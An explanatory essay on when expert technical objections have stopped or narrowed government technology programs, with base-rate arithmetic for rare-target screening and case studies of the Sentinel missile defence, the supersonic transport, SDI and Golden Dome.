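# When expert technical objections have stopped government technology programs

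## What counts as stopping a program, and the arithmetic behind many objections

An expert technical objection is an argument, by people with relevant technical knowledge, that a government program cannot do what its sponsors claim or will cause harm they have not accounted for. Scientists and engineers have raised such objections in public hearings, in open letters and in reports that only officials read. The best documented disputes begin in the late 1960s, when American physicists argued against a planned missile defence system. Later ones concerned a supersonic airliner, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would hold, lie-detector tests for staff at nuclear weapons laboratories, voting over the internet, software to identify terrorists or predict crime, and an algorithm that set British pupils' exam grades in 2020. Some of those programs ended, while others shrank, moved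 to another agency, or came back years later under a new name.

To learn from these cases, we need to know what happened to each program and whether the objection had much to do with it. It also helps to know a short calculation about rare events, because many of the objections depend on it.

### What became of the program

"Stopped" is often the wrong word, because it covers several quite different fates. Five labels keep them apart:

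- Cancelled: the program ended, and nothing with the same function replaced it within about a year.
- Narrowed: the program continued, but covered fewer people, ran at fewer sites or used a weaker technical part.
- Replaced: the program ended in name, and its function passed to another program, agency or contractor.
- Revived: a program with the same function returned after a gap of a year or more.
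- Unaffected: the program went on much as before.

The one-year cutoff is arbitrary, and a label can become outdated because a program that looks cancelled in one decade may return in the next.

Leemans (1984), in *Causes of Policy Change*, wrote that hardly any policy ends without a successor in the same field, and that the few exceptions include emergency measures such as wartime food rationing. Successors are common partly because the government function a program serves often survives the program. Krause, Yi and Feiock (2014), in *What Happens after Program Termination?*, distinguish functions, organisations, policies and programs, and programs are the narrowest of these and the easiest to end. Birchall, in *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, gives an example from Oklahoma, where a program of public training schools ended abruptly and its mandate moved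 to psychiatric hospitals.

Published counts tend to combine different kinds of stopping. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated decision systems (software that helps officials make decisions about people, or replaces their judgement) that had been "paused or cancelled" in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Its total does not separate pauses from cancellations. Thirty-one of the systems had already gone into use, nine had reached a pilot and three were still in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria adopted in advance, many of them on facial recognition, though the researchers could not rule out that police in some of those places had already tried the technology.

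Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms and classed 24 of the systems as abandoned, meaning that someone with authority over the system chose to stop developing or using it because of its harms. But they counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. PredPol, a crime-prediction product, meets that rule because the Los Angeles police stopped using it. One month later, the company changed its name to Geolitica, and in 2023 another police-technology firm, SoundThinking, acquired intellectual property from it and kept versions of the software going. Los Angeles dropped the product, but it is much less clear that the function it served ended.

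### Whether the objection caused the decision

A cancellation that follows an objection is, by itself, weak evidence that the objection caused it. To judge the cause, it helps to check whether the objection came before the decision, what reason the decision-maker gave, what other pressures were at work, and what would probably have happened without the objection.

The order of events is the easiest evidence to establish, but it settles the least. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to testing causal claims within a single case, Collier (2011) calls this a hoop test. Failing it rules out a claim, but passing it only keeps the claim possible. A private memo in which a minister credits the engineers' report for a change of mind would be a "smoking gun", which confirms the claim if found but weakens it only somewhat if absent.

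The reasons officials give for ending a program may not be the real ones. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, DeLeon (1982) gave three rationales for ending programs: cost, inefficiency and political ideology. He thought ideology the most important, but officials prefer to cite the other two. Birchall interviewed senior managers about two climate programs that New Zealand dropped after its 2008 change of government, and concluded that ideology was the main reason, with money and inefficiency possibly contributing. A technical objection can therefore give officials a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do. An objection can also influence a decision without officials acknowledging it, since governments dislike admitting mistakes. Often no reason is on record. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners of abandoned algorithms published one, and suspected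 that some motives, such as shareholder pressure, never reached public sources.

Other pressures are nearly always present. Redden and colleagues recorded every factor they could find behind each of their 61 cases. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked appear in 31, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. The full list has 147 entries, or about 2.4 per system. Technical evidence seldom stops a program by itself. According to Birchall's account of the research, Japan went on isolating leprosy patients long after scientists knew that most of them did not need it, and the policy ended only when a skilful reformer persuaded the key people to abolish it.

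The hardest question is what would have happened without the objection, because nobody can observe the answer. In an essay on judging advocacy for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt compare two large American campaigns that resembled each other in many ways, one for health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, and one for a cap on carbon emissions, which failed. They write that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", and they doubt that any single organisation ever deserves the credit for a law. It is easier to answer how much an objection added to causes that were already pushing the same way, and Kane, Levine and colleagues recommend a method based on roughly that idea in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*. The 2019 addendum to Collier's article makes the related correction that rival explanations need not exclude one another.

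Leemans's detailed account of a Dutch sea defence shows how the checks work together. After the flood of 1953, which drowned 1,835 people, a committee of water engineers planned to dam most of the sea arms in the south-west of the country. The last and most difficult was the Oosterschelde, nine kilometres wide. By the time its turn came, environmental groups wanted to save its tidal waters, and staff and students at the technical college in Delft had proposed a half-open dam that would let the tide through and close in a storm. The Department of Waterways did not adopt the idea. In 1973 a new coalition that included two small parties with strong environmental policies took office and appointed a committee of experts from several disciplines. Within six months the committee recommended a half-open dam, more or less the Delft design.

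The Delft proposal came before the decision, so it meets the test of timing. It also offered a way to meet the government's stated aim of reconciling safety with nature. But there was also a popular movement and a change of government, and the same proposal had got nowhere under the previous ministers. The Department would probably have built its closed dam if the election had not intervened. The new cabinet, however, would have faced a much harder choice between flood deaths and the loss of the estuary if it had not had the Delft design. It is fair to conclude that politics reopened the decision and the engineers shaped the result. The program continued with a different dam, so "narrowed" is the closest label, though an imperfect one.

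### The kinds of objection

Technical objections come in a handful of kinds, and a single letter or report may combine several.

Some objections concern a target so rare that even a good test gives far more wrong detections than right ones. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, made this point about polygraphs with a table of hypothetical spies and employees. Other objections concern a target that nobody has defined. Computer scientists who wrote to the US government in 2017 to oppose automated vetting of visa applicants made this a central complaint, arguing that software can't learn to find a quality that no one can measure. In military and security programs, the usual worry is that an opponent can defeat the system for far less than it cost to build, by using a decoy, a disguise or somebody else's identity.

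A critic may also have found a flaw and demonstrated it. Johnson and colleagues rate large audits as highly effective here. Their example is Gender Shades, which measured how unevenly commercial facial recognition performed across race and gender. Many organisations cited the study when they suspended the sale or use of facial recognition. Finally, the data may be biased. Police records hold arrests, and an arrest is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for a crime, so software trained on the records learns where police have made arrests.

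Better engineering can resolve a technical objection but not an objection of principle. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a more accurate surveillance system could still violate people's rights.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

Suppose a government wants to find guilty people in a population of 10 million, where one person in 100,000 is guilty. That makes 100 guilty people and 9,999,900 innocent ones. A test that is right 99% of the time for each group would flag 99 of the guilty and 99,999 (1%) of the innocent. Of the 100,098 people flagged, only 99, or about one in a thousand, would be guilty.

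The general formula needs three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of the population that has the trait. The sensitivity, s, is the share of guilty people whom the test flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent people whom it flags. In a population of N people there are bN guilty, of whom the test flags sbN, and (1 − b)N innocent, of whom it flags f(1 − b)N. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flags that are correct, is the first group of flags divided by all of them, and N cancels:

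positive predictive value = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same test gives very different results as the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are correct | Innocent people flagged for each guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,010 |

When the target is very rare, the formula is close to sb/f, so raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% does almost nothing. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth makes each flag almost ten times as likely to be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the base rate, which in the example means one mistake per 100,000 innocent people. Accuracy is a poor guide because a test that cleared everybody would be right about 99.999% of the population and catch no one.

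Critics of counterterrorism software have leaned heavily on this calculation. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, imagined a system with a false positive rate of 1% that sifts a billion possible plots a year, one of them real. It raises 10 million false alarms for that one plot. (Schneier puts the daily load at 270,000 alarms; dividing 10 million by 365 gives about 27,000, which is still hopeless.)

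*Total Information Awareness Programs* (Belasco 2003), a briefing for the US Congress, gave an official version of this arithmetic. It compared a real trial of fraud-detection tools with a hypothetical search for terrorists. In the trial, the tools caught half of 100,000 fraudulent card transactions and wrongly flagged a fifth of 400,000 honest ones, so investigators would check 2.6 cases for each fraud they found. The terrorist search assumed 5,000 terrorists among a million records, with the tools flagging 30% of the terrorists and 30% of everyone else. Investigators would then check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists, or 200 cases for each terrorist found.

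The second example is weaker than it looks. A tool that flags 30% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent can't tell them apart, so investigators would do as well by picking names at random. The 200 to 1 ratio just reflects the base rate of one in 200. If the tools had performed as they did on the card data, the ratio would have been about 81 to 1. That is still bad, but a defender of the program could fairly have said that it is less than half as bad.

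### When the argument fails

The formula gives the share of flags that are correct, but whether the flags are worth having depends on how they are followed up. In the worked example, the test flags about 100,000 people, one-hundredth of the original population, including 99 of the 100 who are guilty. If a $2 phone call reliably settles each case, finding each guilty person costs about $2,000, which is cheap if the crime is serious. If each flag requires a $5,000 investigation, the cost is about $5 million per guilty person. Card companies can tolerate many false alarms because each one only means a call to the customer about an odd purchase.

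Repeated checks also help, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told critics that it would tag people as suspects only after multiple checks. If the example's test is run a second time on everyone it flagged, about one flag in eleven is correct. After a third run, nine in ten are correct. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, which they often are not. An innocent person whose file contains a mistake will fail every check that relies on that file, and Belasco warned that linking large databases could multiply the mistakes.

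The base rate also depends partly on whom an agency chooses to test. The base rate problem is worst in screening, which means testing many people when no particular event or suspect is under investigation. Guilty people are far more common among those who already have some link to a known suspect, so a mediocre test may be useful there. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper therefore opposed mining data to discover unknown terrorists and wanted agencies to get better at combining information about specific suspects.

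The formula treats a test's sensitivity as fixed, but in the card-fraud research the catch rate fell from 80% to 50% when the share of fraudulent transactions dropped from 50% to 20%. Terrorist attacks are far rarer than card fraud, so there are far fewer examples to learn from.

The defence holds only if the second check is real, cheap and done before anyone gets hurt. Australia's "robodebt" system, which ran for nearly four years and matched records to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits, had no such check. Neither did a fraud-detection system in Michigan. In both places, people flagged by the software had to prove that they did not owe the money, and Redden and colleagues link the wrongful accusations to bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown.

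## Missile defence and the supersonic airliner, 1967 to 2026

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, explained in a San Francisco speech why no defence could protect American cities from a heavy Soviet missile attack. He ended by announcing that the United States would still build a missile defence system, called Sentinel. It was meant to shield the whole country from the few missiles China might soon have, stop a missile that the Soviet Union launched by accident, and give some protection to the silos of America's Minuteman missiles. Like other antiballistic missile (ABM) systems of the time, it would use nuclear explosions to destroy incoming warheads.

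The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966) advised the Pentagon that the United States needed a missile defence because the Soviet Union was already building one around its cities. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that a full-scale system might save 50 to 80 million American lives in an all-out war, according to Time's *The ABM* (1969). But an election was coming, and the Republicans were ready to accuse President Johnson of leaving the country undefended. *The ABM* gives domestic politics at least as much weight as any foreign threat in Johnson's decision to deploy a system, and McNamara himself called the grounds for it "marginal".

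### Decoys and saturation

Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor. Spartan had a range of about 400 miles and would explode above the atmosphere, where X-rays from its warhead could wreck a target at a distance. Sprint had a much shorter range but accelerated very fast, and would intercept whatever got past Spartan seconds before impact. Large radars had to find the targets and guide both interceptors.

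In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin set out the case against the system in Scientific American. Bethe, a Nobel laureate at Cornell, had helped to develop the atomic bomb. Garwin worked at IBM, and both men had advised the government on weapons for years. Their main argument is that decoys work in space, because without air resistance a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. An attacker can release a swarm of balloons with each warhead, or hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it resembles the decoys. Clouds of thin metal wire can confuse the radar further. The atmosphere slows the lighter objects and makes the warhead stand out, but too late for Spartan to intercept it. Only Sprint can still reach it, and because Sprint protects only a small area around its own base, the system can defend only the places that have Sprints, not the whole country.

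Decoys also use up interceptors. Suppose an attacker fires ten missiles, each carrying one warhead and twenty decoys. The radar detects 210 objects, of which ten are warheads, and a defender who can't tell them apart must shoot at all of them. This is another rare-target problem, but here the opponent decides how rare the targets are. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could also blind the radars, and the defender's own interceptors might cause some of that blinding. All these measures were cheap compared with the defence, and China would be designing its missiles after newspapers had described Sentinel.

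Scholars now dispute how far Bethe and Garwin meant to go, though anyone could check the physics of the decoys, whatever the two men's motives. The historian Benjamin Wilson has argued that they submitted a draft supporting the light system, that the magazine's editors reversed its argument, and that both men went on working for weapons makers. Matias's review *Strange Stability* (2026), named after Wilson's book, accepts that account. Bernstein's *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026) rejects much of it. Garwin wrote to every senator in July 1969 to oppose the next version of the system, and stated openly in the letter that he had contributed to its concepts. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin did any outside defence contracting after about 1952. But he concedes that the editors advertised the article as showing that cheap countermeasures would "nullify" any system yet proposed, while Bethe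 and Garwin wrote of reducing a system's effectiveness. Their wording left room for a modest defence of some targets, and Time reported that Bethe could accept Sprint missiles around Minuteman silos.

### Bombs in the suburbs

The Pentagon then made a mistake that had little to do with physics when it chose where to put the bases. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), describes it using interviews and local newspapers. In November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for bases. Eight were near major cities, among them Boston, Chicago, New York and Seattle. The announced mission did not require bases so close to cities, since Spartan could reach 400 miles. The obvious reason to put them there was to keep open the option of a much larger defence against the Soviet Union, an idea McNamara had just rejected as unworkable at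 any price.

Newell Mack, a graduate student of biophysics in Seattle, noticed the oddity and wrote to Bethe. He learned the exact sites by writing to newspapers and city officials, and by the summer of 1968 he could show his congressman that at least seven of the first ten were very close to population centres. Seattle's site was Fort Lawton, an old Army base inside the city that the mayor wanted for a park. Mack's colleagues briefed officials and citizens' groups. They repeated the argument that the system was easy to defeat, but put more weight on the local arguments that the base could just as well stand some distance away and that a base in the city would make Seattle a prime target and expose its people to the risk of a nuclear accident. In December 1968 the Army moved the site to Bainbridge Island, a fashionable residential area, where the residents opposed it too.

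Scientists led the opposition near Chicago from the start. In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, read in his local paper that the Army planned a base in the western suburbs. He belonged to a lunch group that had discussed missile defence for years. Some members did not object to a thin defence, but none saw any reason to put nuclear warheads in a metropolitan area. They spent two weeks reading congressional hearings and telephoning the Sentinel command in Alabama before they went to the press. On 15 November a two-inch headline read "A-Missile Sites in Western Suburbs".

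The Army handled the next few weeks badly. It sent nobody to a public meeting in the suburb of Westchester, saying that information about the sites was secret. Two Argonne physicists attended, and all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people present raised their hands against the base. At another briefing, someone asked a colonel how far from Chicago the base could be without losing effectiveness. He declined to answer "for security reasons", and the physicists then told reporters that anyone could work it out from the Spartan's published range.

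The Army next chose Libertyville, a more conservative town north of Chicago, and sent the general in charge of Sentinel and the Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, to speak there. The general insisted that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. Physicists in the audience handed out a map of the sixty square miles that one warhead would flatten and burn, and afterwards quoted the government's handbook on nuclear weapons, according to which such an accident was always possible. Foster conceded that the system might "thicken" into a defence against Soviet missiles. In January 1969 more than 2,000 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, and a former Army research official who was there wrote to Foster the next morning that Congress might well have to cancel the system.

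By February Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all hostile. The new Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work for a review. On 14 March President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard, and changed its main purpose to protecting Minuteman silos from a Soviet first strike.

### How much was physics?

The accident argument did the most to rouse the suburbs, but it was also the one the experts agreed on least. David Inglis, a senior Argonne physicist, took the danger seriously, while Bethe told reporters that Sentinel's safety did not trouble him, according to Time. Primack and von Hippel, who sympathise with the Argonne group, agree that the chance of an accidental explosion was remote. Most of the scientists cared far more about the arms race, but they had found that the public, after ignoring that larger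 risk for twenty years, would listen to warnings about a small one nearby.

The evidence that local protest caused the move is unusually good. A Pentagon analysis of newspaper editorials found that papers which had supported Sentinel turned against it when the Chicago protest started, "led by a group of nuclear physicists". Daniel Fink, Foster's deputy, later said that he would have put the bases further out if he had foreseen the outcry. Nixon's change also matched the local complaint, because he moved the warheads but kept the interceptors and radars. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) opposed the altered system as well, and many scientists feared that they had only made an unnecessary program easier to sell.

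The protests had made missile defence a national issue, and Congress then heard the technical case in full. Witnesses told Senate committees about decoys, the vulnerability of the radars, the complexity of the system and the impossibility of testing it. Laird replied that building the first two sites was the way to find out whether it worked. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly, and Vice President Agnew's vote let the program go ahead. A year later the administration asked for more sites, and the witnesses pointed out that nobody had answered their criticisms and that China had still not tested a missile able to reach the United States. The Senate Armed Services Committee, normally friendly to weapons programs, refused four sites meant for defence against China but approved two more at Minuteman bases. The full Senate narrowly agreed, after a White House aide showed wavering senators a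 telegram in which the American arms negotiator said that expansion was essential to the talks.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each side to two missile defence sites and 200 interceptors. Laird testified that he had accepted it because, after three and a half years of trying, he no longer expected Congress to pay for the full system. His testimony is close to conclusive evidence that Congress influenced his decision, but it is evidence of the scientists' influence only to the extent that they swayed Congress. The United States finished one site, in North Dakota, in 1975. The day after it became fully operational, the House voted to close it, and the Army shut it down within months.

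Suburban anger stopped the city sites, and the technical objections later gave senators grounds to refuse expansion. Neither would probably have been enough alone. If the Pentagon had chosen remote sites in 1967, as the range of its own missile allowed, the first fifteen bases might well have been built. If the case about decoys and radars had not been ready for 1969, moving the bases would have settled the matter. The delay also had a consequence that the critics had feared. Von Hippel notes in the obituary *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* that worry about missile defences drove both sides to put several warheads on each missile.

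### The supersonic transport

During the ABM debate the administration sometimes cited independent experts in support of its system, although several of them had privately advised against it. An adviser who had accepted confidentiality could not easily correct the record. The dispute over the supersonic transport (SST) made this problem clear.

The government had been paying most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner since the mid-1960s, with Boeing as the builder. Supporters said that Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union had a rival plane too, so America would lose sales, jobs and its lead in aviation if it stayed out. They expected airlines to buy about 500, enough to repay the government's investment.

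Critics' first objection was the sonic boom. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a cone of compressed air behind it, and people on the ground hear the edge of that cone as a bang. The boom follows the plane throughout its supersonic flight, along a strip about fifty miles wide. A 2,500-mile flight across the United States would expose about 125,000 square miles to the boom, an area that would hold more than 8 million people at the average population density of the time. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to test public reaction, causing more than 1,200 booms. By the end, about a quarter of the residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with them. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, collected such results and founded a league to publicise them.

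The administration responded by promising that the plane would fly supersonically only over the sea. That dealt with most of the booms, but it ruled out supersonic routes across the continent and so weakened the claim that the plane would make a profit. Airport noise was a similar problem. A supersonic plane needs narrow engines with fast exhaust, which is loud. Garwin told Congress in 1970 that one SST taking off would make as much noise to the side of the runway as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. A fiftyfold difference in sound energy is 17 decibels (10 × log₁₀ 50), which is a very large gap to close by muffling an engine. Heavier silencers would have reduced the passenger capacity or range, and the plane had little of either to spare. Each of these objections had a possible engineering remedy, but the remedies made the economics worse, and economists as far apart as Milton Friedman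 and Paul Samuelson opposed the subsidy.

Garwin had already told the White House most of this. In early 1969 he chaired a panel for the president's science adviser that recommended the government stop paying for the plane. Nixon continued the program and kept the panel's report secret. Another set of reviews, by officials from several departments, was also largely critical, and members of Congress forced its release that autumn. Garwin then testified as a private citizen, using public information and without disclosing his panel's report. Officials of two environmental groups, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, sued for the report, and the science adviser wrote to their lawyer about the case on 17 August 1971 (Primack and von Hippel, *Advice and Dissent*, 1974, notes).

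The Senate voted against the money in December 1970, and in March 1971 both houses ended the program, the Senate by 51 to 46 and the House by fewer than fifteen votes. The public could not read the report until five months later, so its release cannot have caused the cancellation. Garwin's testimony, the released departmental reviews and Shurcliff's campaign all came before the vote and could have contributed to it. So could the new environmental movement, a tight budget, and the opposition of senators such as William Proxmire, who disliked the subsidy on principle. The warning that exhaust in the upper atmosphere might damage the ozone layer later became famous, but it came too late to matter much. A physicist raised one version of it weeks before the vote, and supporters of the plane mocked him for his interest in flying saucers. The more serious version, about nitrogen oxides, appeared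 in print in August.

The experts probably made a difference to the close vote, because the members who switched did so over money and the experts had shown that the program did not make financial sense. Boeing did not continue the program with its own money, which supports their view, as does Concorde's commercial failure. Von Hippel treats that failure as proof that Garwin was right, though Concorde was much smaller than the American design and so a harsher test of whether a supersonic airliner could make money. The program counts as cancelled, and more than fifty years later no American-made supersonic airliner has entered service. The government banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban.

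Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, concludes that Nixon dismantled the presidential advisory system because a few of its members had publicly and persuasively opposed him on the ABM and the SST. Von Hippel thinks Garwin's part in both disputes was probably a large reason. The President's Science Advisory Committee ended in 1973, and later administrations drew more of their advisers from military and industrial work. When the next big missile defence program began, most of the scientists who doubted it were outside the government.

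### "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was to study lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them in orbit. The hope was to destroy missiles in their boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when a rocket is bright, slow and still carrying all its warheads and decoys. That would avoid the problem that had defeated Sentinel.

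It brought a different problem, and simple geometry shows its size. Satellites circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong place. If an interceptor can reach targets within a distance r before the rocket burns out, it covers an area of πr². The sphere on which the satellites move has an area of 4πR², where R is the distance from the Earth's centre to the orbit. To keep one interceptor always in reach of a launch site takes roughly

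number of interceptors ≈ 4πR² / πr² = 4R² / r²

For an orbit 500 km up, R is about 6,870 km. A large Soviet missile of the 1980s burned for about 300 seconds. If detection and the decision to fire take 100 seconds, and the interceptor then averages 4 km a second for the remaining 200, its reach is 800 km and the defender needs about 295 interceptors in orbit. If the attacker builds a rocket that burns out after 200 seconds, the reach halves and the number quadruples to about 1,180. These figures are for one missile, and ten launched together from the same place need ten times as many interceptors. Choosing orbits well reduces the number somewhat, and spares to cover failures increase it, but a single change to the attacker's rocket design still forces the defender to add interceptors all round the globe.

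In their 1984 *Scientific American* article, *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues argued that the program was unlikely ever to protect the whole nation and would greatly expand the arms race. A paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that year called the prospect of protecting the population "so remote" that national policy should not rest on it.

The critics made errors that their opponents used against them. In Commentary (1984), the astronomer Robert Jastrow described how devastating the scientists' reports had seemed, with their lists of cheap countermeasures such as spinning a missile so that a laser could not burn through it. He then attacked their calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which Bethe and Garwin had advised, had first estimated that the defence would need thousands of laser satellites, then cut that number by more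 than half. Jastrow's criticism of the care taken with the calculations was fair, but the corrected number was still large, and it depended on missiles that the Soviet Union could redesign.

The two sides also disagreed about what it meant for the defence to work. A correspondent defending Jastrow in Physics Today complained that Bethe and Garwin had shown only that a defence good enough to disarm the Soviet Union was impossible. If the Soviet Union fired 6,000 warheads at a defence with three layers, and each layer stopped 80% of what reached it, 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) would get through, or 48 warheads. Forty-eight nuclear explosions would be an unprecedented catastrophe, so the defence would fail to protect the population. It would, however, do very well at making a Soviet planner unsure of destroying American missiles in their silos. Reagan had promised to protect the population, but many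 of the program's defenders in the Pentagon soon argued for creating that uncertainty instead.

### Parnas and the software

The layered calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military programs, thought the software made this assumption unsafe. He joined a panel advising SDI on its computing, at $1,000 a day, but resigned in June 1985 and published his reasons as a set of short essays.

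Parnas based his argument on the nature of software. An engineer who tests a bridge at a few loads can trust it at the loads in between, because small changes in load have small effects. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and a single wrong character can make it fail completely in one of them while it works in all the rest. Engineers therefore make large programs reliable by using them and repairing the faults they find, often for years. This would not be possible with SDI's software, because nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would leave only minutes, too few to debug the software. Its designers also could not know what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like. Parnas explained why proposed cures such as better programming methods, artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of correctness each fell short. A proof, for example, shows that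 a program meets its specification, and nobody could write SDI's specification with confidence. He concluded that the country could never have good reason to trust the system, even if it happened to work.

If the calculation above includes a one-in-ten chance that a shared software fault disables all three layers at once, the expected number of warheads getting through rises from 48 to about 643, with nearly all of the increase coming from that one case.

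The panel Parnas had left replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers planned the whole system around it. It wanted many groups of weapons that could each fight alone and exchanged little information, so that a fault in one would not spread. It also blamed SDI's contractors for treating software as something to add at the end. This design answers much of the worry about shared failure, though copies of the same program can still share the same fault. It does not answer the worry about testing, since the groups still could not be tested against a real attack before one came. Later writers have tended to agree with Parnas about the importance of the software. A historical account in Physics World treats the physics of hitting a missile as probably soluble with enough money, and the computing as harder.

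### How the program shrank

The most authoritative technical judgment came in April 1987 from the American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists. Its study group, which included people from weapons laboratories and had access to secret work, examined lasers and particle beams. It concluded that the government would need a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack. Some chemical lasers needed at least a hundred times more power, and excimer lasers needed about ten thousand times more. SDI's managers called the conclusions too pessimistic.

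The group had found that the weapons were not ready, so a supporter could accept every number and still conclude that the country should fund the research. Congress largely did fund it, though it gave the program less than Reagan asked for. Thousands of academic scientists had pledged to take no SDI money, but the work went on in government laboratories and companies.

The program's goals still shrank. The Joint Chiefs asked for a first phase that would stop only part of a Soviet strike, to protect America's own missiles, at an estimated cost of $75 billion. In 1991 the first President Bush cut the goal again, to stopping up to about 200 warheads from an accidental launch or a small attacker. In 1993 the Clinton administration dropped the name Strategic Defense Initiative. Garwin (2000) described the ground-based system that followed, which was meant to stop "four or five" warheads, or perhaps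 a few tens, from a "rogue state" by hitting them with interceptors. The United States left the ABM treaty in 2002 and installed the first of these interceptors in Alaska in 2004.

"Narrowed" is the right label, but it is hard to tell how much of the narrowing the physicists caused. The Soviet Union, the original target, collapsed in 1991. The 1987 study did weaken the case for lasers, and later designs relied on interceptors that collide with their targets. The military also did not want a partial defence at that price. The critics may deserve more credit for setting the standard by which everyone judged the program than for any single cut.

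Missile defence has also improved since then, and some writers think the sceptics should admit it. Noahpinion's *Why so many of us were wrong about missile defense* blames critics for relying on experts such as Theodore Postol of MIT, who claimed after the 1991 Gulf War that the Patriot system had shot down almost nothing. Systems against shorter-range missiles have since done well, and Physics Today's *Media examine missile defense, from SDI to THAAD* (2017) pictures one in a successful test that July. Shorter-range missiles are slower, and defences can intercept them inside the atmosphere, where the air strips light decoys away. The system for long-range missiles has a worse record, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Missile Defense* describes repeated test failures and strong criticism from government-commissioned reviews. Some missile defences therefore work, but Bethe and Garwin's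 1968 article was about defending the whole country against long-range missiles with decoys, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a defence.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defence against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a group that includes Russia and China. In May he announced the system as Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit. He said it would cost $175 billion and be finished in about three years. The plan revived SDI's main goal after more than thirty years.

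Weeks after Trump's order, the American Physical Society published a new study of defence against long-range missiles. Its panel looked only at the easiest case, a small attack by North Korea, and still judged an effective defence to be a daunting challenge. It found that stopping a single missile from orbit would take more than a thousand interceptors, and that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles fired together would take about 16,000. The rough formula gives about 1,200 and 12,000 for a reach of 400 km, so the result comes from the same geometry that was a problem for SDI. The Society has made mistakes in this field, including one reported in *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense*, a news item on the site of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group, but the geometry does not depend on one panel's work. Cheaper rockets change the economics, since putting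 thousands of satellites in orbit was out of the question in 1987 and is now routine.

The Golden Dome program has gone ahead. Congress gave it about $25 billion in July 2025 through a budget reconciliation act. In August 2026 its head, General Michael Guetlein, announced that twelve companies had passed the first of four tests in a prize competition for orbital interceptors. That test covered components on the ground, and flight tests begin in 2027. The first large trials of the wider system concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026), which suggests that managers have accepted part of Parnas's argument. Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, has since said that the command system passed with "flying colors". However, the Pentagon has released few details, and a rehearsal against known targets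 does not answer Parnas's point that an enemy will plan attacks to surprise the system.

Golden Dome's stated goal has narrowed. In September 2026, Guetlein said the priority was to stop a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a rogue state, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage would connect existing weapons by 2028, and newer technology would follow by 2035. This plan is much closer to the Sentinel of 1967 than to the order of 2025, and closer to what the physicists thought conceivable. Nobody has shown that their objections caused the change. Guetlein has said that outside analysts do not understand his design. The Congressional Budget Office, which the Pentagon refused to brief, estimated in May 2026 that a system meeting the full order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.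 Guetlein's own figure is $185 billion.

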